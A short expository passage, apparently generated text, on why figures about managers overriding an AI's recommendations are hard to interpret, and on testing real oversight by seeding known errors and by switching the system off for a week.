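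Even good figures could be hard to interpret. If managers rejected 20% of an AI's recommendations last year and 2% this year, the system may have improved or the managers may have stopped checking. A company could find out by secretly including a few recommendations with known errors and counting how many the managers catch. It could also switch the system off for a week to see whether anyone can still approve a loan or pay a supplier. If nobody can, the managers can't take those decisions back at short notice, even if the company's rules put them in charge.
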